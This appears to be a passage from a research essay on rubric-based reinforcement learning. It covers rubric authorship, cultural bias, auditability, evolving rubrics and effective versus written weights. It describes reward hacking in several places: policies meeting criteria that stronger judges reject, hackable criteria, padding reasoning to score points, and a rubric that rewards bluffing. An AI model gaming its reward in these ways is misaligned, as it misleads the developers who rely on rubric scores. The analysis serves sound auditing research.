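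A detailed reference answer determines most of a rubric's content. The reference answer on bicarbonate already contains the formula and dose that the rubric requires, so GPT-4o mostly turned someone else's answer into a checklist.

One question in the science set asks whether boric acid dissolves better in ethanol or in benzene, and how "immulcifiers" (probably a garbled "emulsifiers") could affect solubility. The reference answer is a single sentence saying that boric acid is more soluble in ethanol. From this o3-mini produced seven criteria, and one of them, with a weight of 4, requires the response to explain how immulcifiers modify solubility and to give an example. The six merits in the rubric add up to 24 points, so a response that says immulcifiers don't exist could lose a sixth of the points, which a response that bluffs could earn. The criterion exists because the question contained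 a mistake and o3-mini repeated it, and presumably not because anyone at Scale AI thinks models should bluff.

The policy can also write the criteria for its own training, as in one version of *Deep Research as Rubric for Reinforcement Learning*. The developer still writes the instructions and decides when the results are good enough, but the content of the criteria comes from the policy's earlier training. Whatever the policy already tends to treat as a good answer can therefore become the standard for its next answers.

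Gunjal and colleagues ran an experiment that comes close to this. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on rubrics that several models had written without reference answers. One of those models, Qwen-7B-Instruct, is closely related to the model being trained. Its rubrics led to a score of 31.9% on HealthBench, compared with 31.1% and 32.7% for rubrics by two larger Qwen models and 34.2% for GPT-4o's. Similar scores don't mean that the criteria were similar, because one rubric could favour caution and another completeness, and the trained models could still score the same.

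### One model in five roles

It is easier to see how much a rubric's content depends on its author when the model stays the same. In *Many Voices, One Reward*, Fu, Yang and colleagues (2026) instructed one language model to write criteria as a user, a domain expert, an educator, an AI researcher and a linguist. In each role, the model wrote about three to seven yes-or-no criteria and weighted each from 1 to 3.

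The instructions already give the roles different values. The user works with AI eight hours a day and resents over-explaining and excessive hedging. The domain expert respects "this depends" more than false confidence. A careful list of conditions could therefore count against a response in the user role and in its favour in the expert role.

One of the test questions asked for the investment strategies and history of every company on the NASDAQ. A single generic evaluator wrote a rubric whose top-weighted criteria required the response to list all the companies and describe each one. The combined rubric from the five roles gave the most weight to admitting that this is impractical and offering a method instead. The two rubrics reward nearly opposite answers because they differ on whether an assistant should attempt an unreasonable request or say that it is unreasonable.

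With the small model Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, the combined rubrics picked the better response in 51.2% of cases on RewardBench-2, a test of how well a scoring method identifies good answers. Pooled criteria from five runs of the generic evaluator did so in 43.9% of cases, so the effect doesn't come only from having more criteria.

Who wrote the rubrics also affected what a model learned. Fu and colleagues trained the same small model on 2,000 real user prompts, once with rubrics from the best generic method and once with the combined rubrics. On the hard subset of HealthBench, the combined rubrics raised the average score from 28.7 to 32.1. Communication quality rose from 43.0 to 55.1, while accuracy fell slightly, from 25.8 to 24.3. Having a linguist and an educator among the authors could plausibly have this effect, but the experiment doesn't isolate their contribution.

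Pooling removes only word-for-word duplicates, so contradictory criteria stay in the rubric. When Fu and colleagues had a model merge similar criteria and delete conflicting ones, accuracy fell by 5 to 15 points on two tests, which suggests that the disagreements carried useful information. The finished rubric doesn't express the position of any real person or simulated role, because the balance between the roles comes from adding up weights that each role assigned separately.

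The researchers chose the five roles and used them for every question. The roles don't include a patient, parent or regulator, and no actual user or linguist took part. The experiment shows that one model will write noticeably different standards depending on the role it is given. A developer that uses only a generic instruction has also chosen a perspective, perhaps without noticing.

### Local laws, food and manners

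Several researchers have argued that HealthBench's criteria reflect American or Western assumptions, even though its authors come from 60 countries. In *Beyond the Rubric*, S. Dey and colleagues (2025) tested Myna Bolo, a chatbot that gives sexual and reproductive health information to women in an underserved community in Mumbai. The chatbot's answers to 244 HealthBench questions scored low, although local health workers had rated several of them highly.

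When a user asked which fish are safe in pregnancy, the chatbot recommended low-mercury fish common in India, such as rohu and katla, but the criteria called for a list of fish sold mainly in the United States. When asked about the cost of a contraceptive coil, it explained that government hospitals fit them free and gave pharmacy prices in rupees, but the criterion required the answer to mention American insurance cover and give a price in dollars. Another user asked about a period two weeks late. The chatbot suggested a pregnancy test "if there's a chance", to avoid presuming that an unmarried woman was sexually active. It got no credit because the criterion required an explicit recommendation to test if sexually active.

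Some of the examples are weaker than others. The user who asked about the laws on breastfeeding in public named no country, so a criterion about how those laws vary between countries is reasonable for a general assistant, though not for one that serves only Mumbai. Dey and colleagues also object to a criterion on postnatal depression that requires naming antidepressants, partly because these aren't available in India without a prescription. The same is true in the United States, so that dispute is really about how much a chatbot should say about drugs. The reviewers co-wrote the paper, and the charity that built the chatbot was a partner in the study.

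Hisada, Endo and colleagues (2025), in *Filling the clinical gaps in the benchmark*, found that 82.1% of HealthBench's scenarios applied directly to Japanese medicine but only 39.1% of the rubrics did. This suggests that patients ask much the same questions everywhere, but the standard for a good answer depends on the country. The 39.1% figure probably exaggerates the mismatch. The rubric counts add up to exactly 5,000, the number of conversations, so each label seems to cover a whole rubric, and one foreign hotline number could be enough to mark a rubric as needing adjustment. Gemini 2.5 Flash did the classifying, rather than a panel of Japanese clinicians.

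In the Kenyan-led critique *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks*, Mutisya, Gitau and colleagues (2025) object to relying on expert opinion at all, because it can turn regional bias and personal habit into a standard. They propose tying rewards to published clinical guidelines, with more weight for stronger evidence. As *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) points out, they did not evaluate the idea. Guidelines would at least make a criterion's source traceable, but they also contain judgments about cost and acceptable risk, so the committees that write them would partly determine the criteria.

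Hiring local authors solves only part of the problem. For *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026), native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic wrote 103 prompts with rubrics and graded 302 responses. Five language models then graded the responses using the same rubrics. The models' scores differed from the native speakers' by 10 to 13 percentage points on average, and all five differed more on cultural prompts than on linguistic ones. The researchers attribute this mainly to implicit criteria, which can't be checked against the text and require a native speaker's judgment.

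In one rubric from the study, the criteria spell out the names Iraqis use for the 25,000-dinar and 10,000-dinar banknotes, which come from the notes' red and green colours. A judge unfamiliar with these names can still check for them. Another criterion gives four points for authentic Iraqi dialect and natural phrasing, which the judge has to assess by its own standard of what sounds authentic. The local author's standard affects the reward only to the extent that the author put it into words.

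Local experts don't share a single standard either. The Egyptian experts were more lenient than the Iraqi ones, both in the criteria they wrote and in what they accepted as a pass. Since only one expert graded each response, some of the gap between judges and experts may come from individual graders' habits.

### Does adopting a text make it the developer's own?

There is a good case that criteria express the values of the developer that trains on them, whoever wrote them. The developer could have read them, edited them or hired different writers. A woman in Mumbai who gets advice about American insurance is no better off because a contracted physician, rather than the developer, wrote the criterion behind it. The developer can't pass responsibility for what a model was trained to do on to the people who wrote the criteria.

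But a developer can be responsible for a criterion without agreeing with it. Gunjal and colleagues say that they turned to language models because rubrics by human annotators are scarce and expensive. That is a reason to use GPT-4o, but not evidence that they approved of what it wrote. Adopting a criterion is evidence of agreement only to the extent that the developer knew what it was adopting. A developer who kept the immulcifier criterion would have endorsed at least the idea that a model should play along with the wording of a question, but only if they had read the criterion.

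This supports the opposite claim, that machine-written criteria nobody reads express no one's considered view. The claim is often right about single items. GPT-4o wrote roughly 155,000 criteria for the medical set, more than a research team is likely to read. But people did make considered decisions about other things, including that correctness should outweigh style and how much an essential item should count compared with an optional one. Where an expert wrote the reference answer, the rubric also reflects that expert's opinion about the case.

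OpenAI trained GPT-4o to give medical advice in a certain manner, with a certain amount of caution, so it may well write criteria that reward the same manner. Scale AI's rubrics could then contain decisions that people at OpenAI made carefully for a different product.

Who wrote a criterion affects what a reader can conclude from it. A physician's criterion is good evidence of what that physician considers important, and weaker evidence about the company that commissioned it. When a model writes the rubrics, the developer's views are easier to find in whatever stays the same across thousands of prompts, such as the instructions and the weight attached to each label. If GPT-4o kept writing criteria that reward telling patients to see a doctor, a reader could first check the instructions to see whether anyone at Scale AI had asked for that.

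## Can a rubric be audited by reading it?

Auditing a rubric takes more than reading it. In an audit, an outsider tests a claim about what the developer rewarded, using evidence that could prove the claim wrong. Researchers often describe rubrics as auditable. Shan and Shao write that rubrics break an evaluation into interpretable, auditable components, and *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, another survey (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), includes explicitness and verifiability in its definition of a rubric. But a rubric can be readable even if no one has read or audited it.

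Gunjal and colleagues' medical set contains about 155,000 criteria. They are readable, but probably nobody has read them all, and anyone who did would still have to check whether the scores followed the text.

### What written criteria make possible

Written criteria let a critic object to a specific requirement. Dey and colleagues could point to the line that required a price in dollars, explain why it was wrong for a user in Mumbai, and propose a replacement. If a reward model had given the chatbot's answer a low score, they would have had only that score, and would have needed many test answers to guess at the cause.

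Changes to a rubric are also easier to see than changes to a reward model. If a developer cuts the weight of "states when it is unsure" from 5 to 1 between two models, a reader who compares the two rubric files line by line will see it immediately. Two versions of a reward model can differ in billions of parameters, and a reader couldn't learn from a list of those differences that the standard for hedging had changed.

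Explicit aggregation also lets a reader break a single score down into verdicts on individual criteria. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, trained models on medical and science rubrics with judges that returned a true-or-false verdict and a short explanation for every criterion. At regular intervals they tested the policy and looked for criteria that the judge newly marked as met but three stronger models all rejected. They found 53,447 such verdicts across four training runs. For each one, they could compare the criterion, the judge's explanation and the three objections, which would be impossible with a reward model's output. GPT-5.4 read the cases and summarized in one sentence what had gone wrong in each.

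This kind of tracing requires a separate verdict on each criterion, which the implicit variant that worked best for Gunjal and colleagues does not produce. When a judge does explain a verdict, the explanation is also generated text and may not describe what led to the verdict.

### How long it would take to read the criteria

To find out what their rubrics contained, Mahmoud and colleagues had a language model classify all 12,956 criteria for 500 prompts, or about 26 per prompt. The prompts are almost certainly medical, although the paper does not name their domain, because the surrounding analysis concerns a medical training run and the sample criteria are about symptoms, treatments and pregnancy. At the same rate, the 12,519 prompts in the medical training set would have about 324,000 criteria. Reading them at ten seconds each would take 900 hours, or about five months of full-time work.

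A reader can seldom judge a criterion in the ten seconds it takes to read one. One sample criterion requires the response to state that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass during pregnancy, which dilutes the blood. A reader has to look at the prompt and know some physiology to decide whether this belongs in the rubric. At a minute per criterion, the job takes 5,400 hours, or nearly three years of work for one person. HealthBench is smaller, and a small team could read all 48,000 of its criteria, which would take about 130 hours at ten seconds each.

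For larger sets, an auditor could read a random sample, which works well for measuring what is common. Reading a thousand criteria would take about seventeen hours at a minute each. From that sample, the auditor could estimate that 10% of the criteria in a training set reward disclaimers, give or take two percentage points. The margin is wider if the auditor draws whole rubrics, because criteria for the same prompt tend to resemble each other. Mahmoud and colleagues examined 500 prompts, which was enough to show that about 90% of the weight rewards a response for including something.

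Sampling is much worse at finding what is rare. If a fraction f of all criteria has some fault, a random sample of n criteria misses the fault entirely with probability

(1 − f)^n

For f = 1% and n = 300, this is about 5%. An auditor who finds nothing wrong in 300 criteria can therefore be fairly confident that fewer than 1% are faulty, but 1% of this training set would be more than 3,200 criteria.

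Suppose that only ten criteria reward recommending a certain company's product. A sample of 3,000 criteria has a 9% chance of including any of them. Searching the full text for the company's name would find all ten within seconds, if the criteria use the name and the auditor thinks to search for it. Ten prompts out of 12,519 may also be too few to change the policy much, but the auditor couldn't tell from the text whether they are.

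A sample of single criteria can't reveal omissions either, because a missing warning doesn't appear in any criterion. To find omissions, the auditor has to read whole rubrics together with their prompts. The auditor could instead have a language model read everything, as Mahmoud and colleagues did on a small scale. That could take far less time, but the audit would depend on how well the model reads.

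### Rubrics that change during training

These estimates assume that the criteria stay the same, but several methods rewrite them while the policy trains. They do this because a fixed rubric provides less signal as the policy improves and every rollout passes more of it.

Yu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Evolving Rubrics as Rewards for Audio Reasoning*, train a model to answer questions about recordings. Before training, Gemini-3.1-Pro uses each recording, its question and the correct answer to write one weighted criterion for each of several fixed dimensions, such as whether the reasoning relies on evidence in the audio. When a question comes up in training, the model answers it eight times. Gemini compares the answers, proposes new criteria aimed at their weaknesses, and judges every answer against the old and new criteria.

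The system then deletes every criterion on which all eight answers received the same verdict. It ranks the rest by how much their verdicts vary and keeps the highest-ranked, up to a fixed number. Gemini assigns new weights to the remaining criteria, and their weighted sum becomes the rubric's part of the reward. The next time the question comes up, the process starts from these criteria. One pass through the 40,176 questions can produce 40,176 revised rubrics, in addition to the originals.

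Suppose the original rubric for a question about a piece of music rewards citing the opening notes. Once all eight answers do so, the system deletes the criterion, so the final rubric mostly lists what the policy still sometimes got wrong. Someone who read only that version could conclude that the developer never cared about evidence from the recording, even though training rewarded it until every answer cited it.

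Whether a criterion is kept also depends little on its importance. Verdicts vary most when half the answers pass, so a trivial criterion that four of the eight answers pass ranks above a serious one that only one answer fails. Gemini can give the serious criterion a high weight only if that criterion is kept.

*EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains a rubric generator alongside the policy. Both are versions of the same Qwen3 model, with separate sets of added parameters. At each step, the policy writes several answers to a prompt and the rubric generator writes several complete rubrics. The judge, DeepSeek-V3.2, scores every answer against every rubric, and an answer's reward is its average score.

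The generator has its own reward, which is higher when a rubric spreads the answers' scores apart, covers different aspects of quality, resembles a rubric written in advance, and helps the policy improve its answers when revising them. The algorithm then updates both the policy and the generator, which writes new rubrics at the next step.

Each answer's reward comes from several rubrics at once, and each rubric is used for only one step. The generator's reward is a more lasting statement of what the developers want, particularly the part based on rubrics written in advance. Those rubrics presumably come from HealthBench's physicians, since HealthBench supplied the training prompts. Ding and colleagues also tested a version without them and report that it still improved the policy. In that version, the generator earns reward for varied criteria that separate the answers and that the policy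 can learn to satisfy, but its reward doesn't tie those criteria to any standard a person wrote.

Shan and Shao list another example, DR Tulu, which trains research agents. They classify its aggregation as evolving along with its criteria, so an auditor might need the scoring rule for each step as well as the rubric's text. They also warn that the criteria can drift and feedback loops can form when the rubric and the policy change together.

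Criteria can even change after a single attempt. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) recommends writing the rubric from the task alone, because a model that writes and scores a rubric in one call tailors the criteria to what the agent did. But some criteria in its system are conditional. If the task is to buy organic blueberries, or ordinary ones if the organic ones are sold out, the system drops the criterion that turns out not to apply. It sometimes also adds criteria for unrequested side effects.

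An auditor of any of these systems needs a log that records, for every reward, the criteria in force at the time, their weights and the verdicts. Unlike a fixed rubric, the log shows when each criterion appeared and disappeared. But its scores are hard to compare over time, because an answer that earned 0.8 early in training might earn 0.4 against later, harder criteria.

### Which faults a reader can find

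*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues, 2026) classifies the ways rubrics fail. Three experts criticised real rubrics in their own words, GPT-5.2 proposed categories, and the experts revised these over four rounds, until further rubrics revealed no new kinds of fault. They worked through 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by models. The first list had eight faults. A later version splits one category, drops another and adds a fault concerning weights, for a total of nine.

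| Fault | Example | What a reader needs to spot it |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective language | Ten points for a summary that is "clear and sufficiently detailed" | The rubric |
| Ungrounded verification | Ten points if the invoice totals are correct, with no totals given | The rubric |
| Non-atomic criterion | One item for a summary that is clear, accurate, comprehensive, concise and engaging | The rubric |
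| Redundant criteria | Separate points for clear writing, clarity of prose and easy reading | The rubric |
| Missing criteria | The user wants a 200-word email with a subject line, and the rubric covers only tone, grammar and spelling | The rubric and the prompt |
| Rigid criterion | The response must use a certain software library, though others would do | The rubric and the prompt |
| Misaligned criterion | A haiku about winter must have five academic citations | The rubric, the prompt and sometimes knowledge of the subject |
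| Hackability | Points for ten pros and ten cons, relevant or not | The rubric, the prompt and a guess at how a policy would exploit it |
| Miscalibrated weighting | Five points for a memo's filename and one for its main recommendation | The criteria, the weights, the prompt and a view of what matters most |

The last column is inferred from the definitions, and Qi and colleagues did not test it in this form. It suggests that a reader can find four of the nine faults from the rubric alone, and most of the others by also reading the prompt. However, a reader can only suspect that a rubric is hackable until a policy has trained on it.

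Even careful readers don't always agree. When the three experts independently applied the earlier list of eight faults, any two of them agreed on 87% of labels. Agreement was lowest, at 80%, on whether a rubric was misaligned or too rigid, which depends on how much strictness the reader tolerates. Model-written and human-written rubrics also tended to have different faults. The experts found subjective language in 87% of the model-written rubrics and 53% of the human-written ones, but they called 63% of the human-written rubrics misaligned or rigid, compared with 20% of the model-written ones.

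Language models were less reliable at finding these faults. Qi and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the definitions and fifty rubrics that the experts had labelled, then scored its answers by F1, which penalizes both missed cases and false alarms and has a maximum of 1. GPT-5.2 scored 0.86 on subjective language, but this is weak evidence of skill because the fault is so common. If three quarters of the rubrics had it, labelling every rubric subjective would also score about 0.86. GPT-5.2 scored zero on hackability, so it correctly identified none of the hackable rubrics, although there were probably only a few.

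The later version of *RIFT* uses a stronger test. Qi and colleagues took 60 human-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks and inserted one known fault at a time, typically into half the criteria. They compared 17 measurements before and after, such as how relevant the criteria are to the task and how necessary a panel considers them. Because each damaged rubric differs from its original only in the inserted fault, a consistent change in a measurement is evidence of what that fault does.

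Making criteria hackable had the largest effect, sharply reducing how necessary they seemed. Deleting criteria left the remaining ones looking as good as before. Merging criteria into bundles made the average criterion look more relevant, because each bundle covers more of the task. A developer who selected rubrics by average relevance would therefore tend to choose bundled criteria, which are harder to score consistently.

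A simple statistical classifier using the 17 measurements named the inserted fault correctly in 75.0% of cases. A strong language model that read the rubrics directly was correct in 56.7%, compared with 12.5% for guessing among the eight options. The test was probably easier than a real audit, because many of the criteria were damaged, each rubric had only one kind of fault, and the model apparently had to decide which fault was present, not whether there was one.

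Qi and colleagues tested the ninth fault separately, by moving points between criteria without changing a word. Of the 17 measurements, 16 didn't react, and the exception was the only one whose formula uses the weights. A reader who has the criteria but not the weights has no way of finding this fault. It also occurs in practice. In 10 of the 48 expert-written rubrics that they could score, the weights tended to be higher for criteria that the panel considered less necessary. (Language models appear to have supplied the panel's ratings, so the experts may have been right in some of these cases.)

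These experiments show how faults in a rubric affect measurements of the rubric, but they don't measure the harm to a policy trained on it, which Qi and colleagues name as the next experiment. In their earlier version, rubrics with more faults more often led a judge to disagree with human preferences. That hints at harm, but the correlation was only 0.16, so counting visible faults is a poor way to predict how well a given rubric will work.

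### What an auditor needs besides the text

An auditor who has read every version of every criterion, with its weight, still needs other information to work out which answers training favoured: the judge model, its instructions and inputs, the aggregation rule, the mix of prompts and any other rewards. Some research papers supply most of this. Mahmoud and colleagues took their rubrics from an existing dataset and published their grading instructions, formula and settings. Each of their main runs took about a day and a half on sixteen high-end processors, so another laboratory could repeat one. The 2026 reports on DeepSeek's and Moonshot's production models don't even include the criteria.

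The choice of judge can change the reward a great deal. On the same medical rubrics and answers, GPT-5's verdicts matched those of a panel of three stronger models 93% of the time, while Qwen3-30B-A3B's matched only 62% of the time. Two developers could therefore publish identical rubrics but reward quite different answers because they use different judges. Some criteria are checked by a program instead of a language model. In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, a tag marks these criteria, so an auditor needs the tags too.

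A judge's instructions can change what a criterion means. Mahmoud and colleagues told their judges to pass a criterion only if the response met every part of it, but not to require every item in a list introduced by "such as", "for example" or "including". An ordinary reader would take "warns of side effects, including bleeding and liver damage" to require both warnings, but under these instructions an answer that mentions only bleeding could pass. Shan and Shao also note that a rubric's wording and format can affect the scores, so even harmless-looking changes in wording can shift a judge's preferences.

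What the judge can see also matters. Yu and colleagues' judge can access the recording and grades the policy's reasoning as well as its answer. If a judge saw only the final answer, a criterion against inventing evidence would not directly discourage invented evidence in the reasoning. For agents, *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* describes scoring the whole rubric twice, with and without the relevant screenshots, because differences between the two passes can expose hallucinations.

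An auditor who doesn't know the rule for combining a rubric's points could easily misread a score. Mahmoud and colleagues scored an untrained model's HealthBench answers with two formulas. HealthBench's own formula subtracts points for faults and divides by the positive points available. The other adds points for every fault avoided and divides by all the points, positive and negative. The same answers scored 0.21 under HealthBench's formula and 0.47 under the other.

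For any one prompt, however, these two scores are linear functions of each other, so GRPO would compute the same advantages from both. An auditor therefore also needs to know the update rule to tell which differences between scores affect training and which only affect the reported number.

The mix of prompts determines how often each criterion applies. A careful criterion about doses for children has no effect if no prompt concerns a child. A developer could make training put more emphasis on sending people to hospital by doubling the share of emergency cases, without editing any rubric.

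Other rewards can counteract the rubric. Yu and colleagues also reward correct answers and the right format, and they lower the reward as the reasoning gets longer. They include this length penalty because longer reasoning tends to satisfy more criteria, so the policy could otherwise earn points by padding. How much detail the policy gives depends partly on the coefficients of these other rewards, which are not in any of the rubrics.

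## Do the written weights match the weights that training applies?

A rubric's weights are its most explicit ranking of values, because they give a number for how much each criterion matters. In group-relative training, however, a criterion affects the policy only through differences in how the answers in a group score on it. The ranking that training applies can therefore differ greatly from the written one, even if the judge makes no mistakes and no other reward interferes.

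### How much each criterion contributes

Take the normalised weighted sum as the reward. Let W be the sum of the weights, c̄_j the fraction of the group's rollouts that pass criterion j, and s the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Subtracting the mean reward and dividing by s gives the advantage of rollout i:

A_i = Σ w_j (c_ij − c̄_j) / (W s)

Criterion j therefore contributes w_j (c_ij − c̄_j) / (W s). If every rollout passes the criterion, or every rollout fails it, c_ij equals c̄_j and the contribution is zero, however large w_j is.

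To compare criteria across a whole group, define the effective share of criterion j as

w_j Cov(c_j, r) / (W Var(r))

where the covariance measures how far passing the criterion goes together with a high reward r. The shares sum to one, because the weighted covariances add up to the variance of the reward.

In the earlier example about a new medicine, the criteria were accuracy (A, weight 5), a warning about a side effect (B, weight 3) and a short list (C, weight 1). All four answers were accurate, and together they covered every combination of meeting or missing B and C. The table compares the written shares with the effective shares for that group, and its last two rows show the comparison when the policy writes different answers.

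| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written share | 56% | 33% | 11% |
| Effective share, original four answers | 0% | 90% | 10% |
| Effective share, only C varies | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Effective share, two answers have only the warning and two only the list | 0% | 150% | −50% |

Accuracy has more than half the written weight but no effect on the update. B has three times the written weight of C but nine times its effective share, because effective share is a share of variance. When criteria vary independently, it is proportional to the squared weight multiplied by the pass rate and the failure rate. In a single answer's advantage, the ratio is still 3:1, since passing or failing B adds or subtracts 0.95, compared with 0.32 for C.

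The negative share in the last row means that training makes lists less likely, even though the rubric awards a point for them. Every answer with a list lacks the warning, so it scores 6/9, while the others score 8/9.

Overlapping criteria also distort the shares. Suppose the author adds "mentions a possible adverse reaction", also with a weight of 3, and the answers that pass it are the same ones that pass B. Together the two items have half the written weight, but their effective share in the original group is 97%. *MatrixReward* (2026) notes that only some methods for adjusting weights during training account for this kind of redundancy.

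Dividing by s can remove the influence of a weight. In the earlier group where only the fourth answer lacked the list, that answer's advantage was −1.73. If it had included the list but been inaccurate, its advantage would also have been −1.73, because the larger gap in reward comes with a proportionally larger standard deviation. The rubric gives accuracy five times the weight of the list, but the two faults get the same penalty. Without the division, the penalties would keep the five-to-one ratio.

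### How often criteria drop out

Many criteria have no effective share. *RuACT* (2026) trained Qwen3-4B with GRPO on Gunjal and colleagues' medical rubrics, with eight answers per prompt, and checked 122,768 combinations of prompt and criterion. All eight answers passed the criterion in 35.7% of combinations and failed it in 25.2%, so about 61% of combinations contributed nothing. This proportion stayed close to 60% at every checkpoint shown.

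In *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026) measured the same thing for three models on four datasets. They found that between 52% and 81% of criteria received the same verdict for every answer in the group. These percentages don't account for each criterion's weight, so they don't show how much of the written weight was inactive.

A criterion that every answer passes often doesn't need to influence training. If the policy is always accurate, pushing it towards accuracy would achieve nothing, and the update can go towards improving qualities that still vary between answers.

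But answers that all pass a criterion can still differ in quality. In *RuACT*, a separate judge model that hadn't seen the verdicts scored answers from 0 to 1 on criteria that all of them had passed or all had failed. The scores differed within the group for 71% of the passed criteria and 29% of the failed ones. Any difference counted, so some of the 71% may be noise in the judge. When every answer passes a criterion but quality differs, *RuACT* has a model split the criterion into narrower ones, which receive half of its weight. The original topic keeps the total weight the developer gave it, but a model now decides which details earn half of it.

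When every answer fails a criterion, its written weight has no effect, even though these are the criteria where the policy falls furthest short. Often the policy could have complied. Adding the criterion to the prompt raised the untrained Qwen3-4B's pass rate on 100 such criteria from 1% to 91%. Ordinary GRPO makes some progress on these criteria, presumably because related prompts teach the same habit. After 200 steps, at least one of eight answers passed on 35% of the criteria that every answer had initially failed. *RuACT*'s full method, which also trains the policy to imitate how it behaves when it can see the criterion, raised this to 43%.

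The more worrying case is a criterion that the policy already meets but could stop meeting. As long as every answer is accurate, accuracy contributes nothing to the update, and rewards for other qualities can make answers less accurate. For instance, a reward for short lists might teach the policy to drop the qualifications that make a statement true. The penalty for drifting from the reference model limits all such changes, but it doesn't protect accuracy any more than it protects punctuation.

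Once failures appear, a large weight does matter. If one answer in a group of eight is inaccurate, and the warning and the list each appear independently in half of the answers, accuracy immediately regains slightly more than half of the effective share. The difficulty is with rare failures. If the policy gives an inaccurate answer once in a hundred attempts, the chance that a group of eight contains at least one is

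1 − 0.99^8 ≈ 7.7%

In the other 92% of groups, accuracy has no effect. A developer might accept a 1% failure rate for formatting, but probably not for drug doses.

### Adjusting the weights on purpose

Some methods deliberately change the written weights during training. *Not Every Rubric Teaches Equally* (Tyagi, Guo and colleagues, 2026) found that the criteria that distinguish a model's sampled answers are not always those with the largest human weights. Its method, POW3R, shifts weight during training towards criteria on which the current answers differ, but keeps the human weights for evaluation. POW3R beat ordinary GRPO in 24 of 30 comparisons and reached the same plateau in 2.5 to 4 times fewer steps.

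*CompoWorld* (2026), which trains general-purpose agents, gives more weight to requirements that the policy often fails. In its gradient, each requirement's coefficient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is its current pass rate. A requirement that 30% of rollouts meet therefore gets seven times the coefficient of one that 90% meet. A requirement that no rollout meets gets the largest coefficient, but the signal it multiplies is zero. Around step 110, the smoothed evaluation score was about 0.75 with this adjustment and 0.70 without it.

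With either method, a published list of weights would describe the result the developer wants, but not how strongly training pushed towards each part of it at any given time. Tyagi and colleagues also distinguish between what should matter in the final answer and what can teach the current policy. The distinction is sensible, but a reader who wants to know what training emphasised would also need the adjusted weights.

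### Rubric Response Theory

Yazdani and colleagues go further and remove the written weights from the training reward. Their method, Rubric Response Theory, borrows from item response theory, the statistics that exam boards use to estimate a student's ability from a pattern of right and wrong answers. It treats each criterion as an exam question and each rollout as a student with an unknown quality z. The probability that a rollout passes criterion j is

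P(pass) = Φ(a_j (z − b_j))

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The difficulty b_j is the quality at which a rollout has an even chance of passing, and the discrimination a_j determines how sharply that chance rises with quality.

A small network takes the prompt and the criterion's text and predicts both numbers. The method then finds the value of z that best fits the rollout's verdicts, under a prior that quality is normally distributed around zero. That value becomes the GRPO reward. New verdicts update the network as the policy changes.

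Under this method, passing an additional criterion always raises the reward if the other verdicts stay the same. But two answers that pass different criteria can rank in the opposite order from the one the written weights imply. Suppose the network assigns difficulties of −1 to accuracy, 0 to the warning and 2 to the short list, with every discrimination at 1 and a prior variance of 1. An accurate answer with a warning and no list then has an estimated quality of about 0.50, while an accurate answer with a list and no warning has about 0.66. The written weights favour the warning by three to one, but the answer with the list scores higher because the list is harder to achieve.

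Even criteria with unanimous verdicts can change the gaps between rewards, because every verdict helps determine the estimate of z.

In the main experiment, Yazdani and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B on four rubric datasets, with eight rollouts per prompt and GPT-5.5 as the judge. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the share of criteria that the policy met rose by 1.7 percentage points on average, and by 2.8 to 5.6 points on the harder medical and science criteria. The score calculated from the written weights also rose by 1.7 points, even though training did not use those weights. The result was also 0.8 points better than POW3R's.

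The evidence for this gain is weak. Each condition had only one training run, and on other models the new method performed about the same as ordinary GRPO (0.2 points worse on Qwen3.5-2B and 0.1 points better on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct).

The reduction in judging may be more useful in practice. The method can estimate which criteria would reveal most about the current rollouts and send only those to the judge. With half the criteria judged, the average score stayed within 0.1 points of ordinary GRPO with full judging, and each training step on the medical and science data took roughly a quarter less time. However, this means that half the criteria someone reads in the rubric may play no part in a given reward, and that the method selects the rest for how informative they are, regardless of their importance.

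The method also assumes that all the criteria in a rubric measure one shared quality. This is reasonable when they are all signs of a competent answer, but less so when they conflict, as when one criterion rewards a full list of warnings and another rewards brevity. Weights exist largely to settle such conflicts, and a single quality scale cannot represent how the developer decided to settle them. Yazdani and colleagues suggest that a version with several quality scales could handle rubrics with explicit trade-offs.

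### Leaving the weighing to the judge

In implicit aggregation, the judge gives one overall rating, which also takes the trade-offs out of the formula. Gunjal and colleagues got their strongest results this way and described fixed weighted sums as more interpretable but potentially brittle. On a subset of 1,000 HealthBench prompts, they report a score of 0.319 for the implicit variant and 0.249 for a judge that gave ratings without a rubric. The explicit variant, which uses a fixed weighted sum, scored below the implicit one but also beat the untrained and instruction-tuned models.

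The advantage of a formula is that anyone can check whether it matches the developer's intentions, and this one doesn't. The instructions for writing the medical rubrics define an essential criterion as one whose absence makes the response invalid, but the explicit formula gives it a weight of only 1.0, compared with 0.7 for an important one. The rubric on bicarbonate has two essential criteria, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall. With the pitfall reworded as a merit, the weights add up to 5.3.

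An answer that meets every criterion except the essential dose recommendation scores 4.3/5.3, or 0.81. An answer that gives the right dose but omits two important items, the detailed calculation and the patient's data, scores 3.9/5.3, or 0.74. The formula thus ranks an answer that is invalid under the instructions above one that gives the right dose.

A judge that rates the whole answer might avoid this mistake by treating an answer about dosing without a dose as a failure, but this isn't guaranteed. The judge receives each criterion's category, and its prompt tells it to consider all the criteria "holistically" and to give lower scores to responses that violate several of them. The prompt doesn't specify how many optional merits, if any, can make up for a missing essential one. That depends on the judge model, so replacing the judge could change the trade-off without any edit to the rubric.

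An outsider could estimate the exchange rate between criteria by giving the implicit judge answers that differ on one criterion at a time, though small differences might not show on a ten-level rating. The outsider could not calculate effective shares from the training logs, because that requires a verdict on every criterion and the implicit judge returns only a total. With explicit aggregation, the written weights can be misleading, but the logs contain the verdicts needed to correct them.

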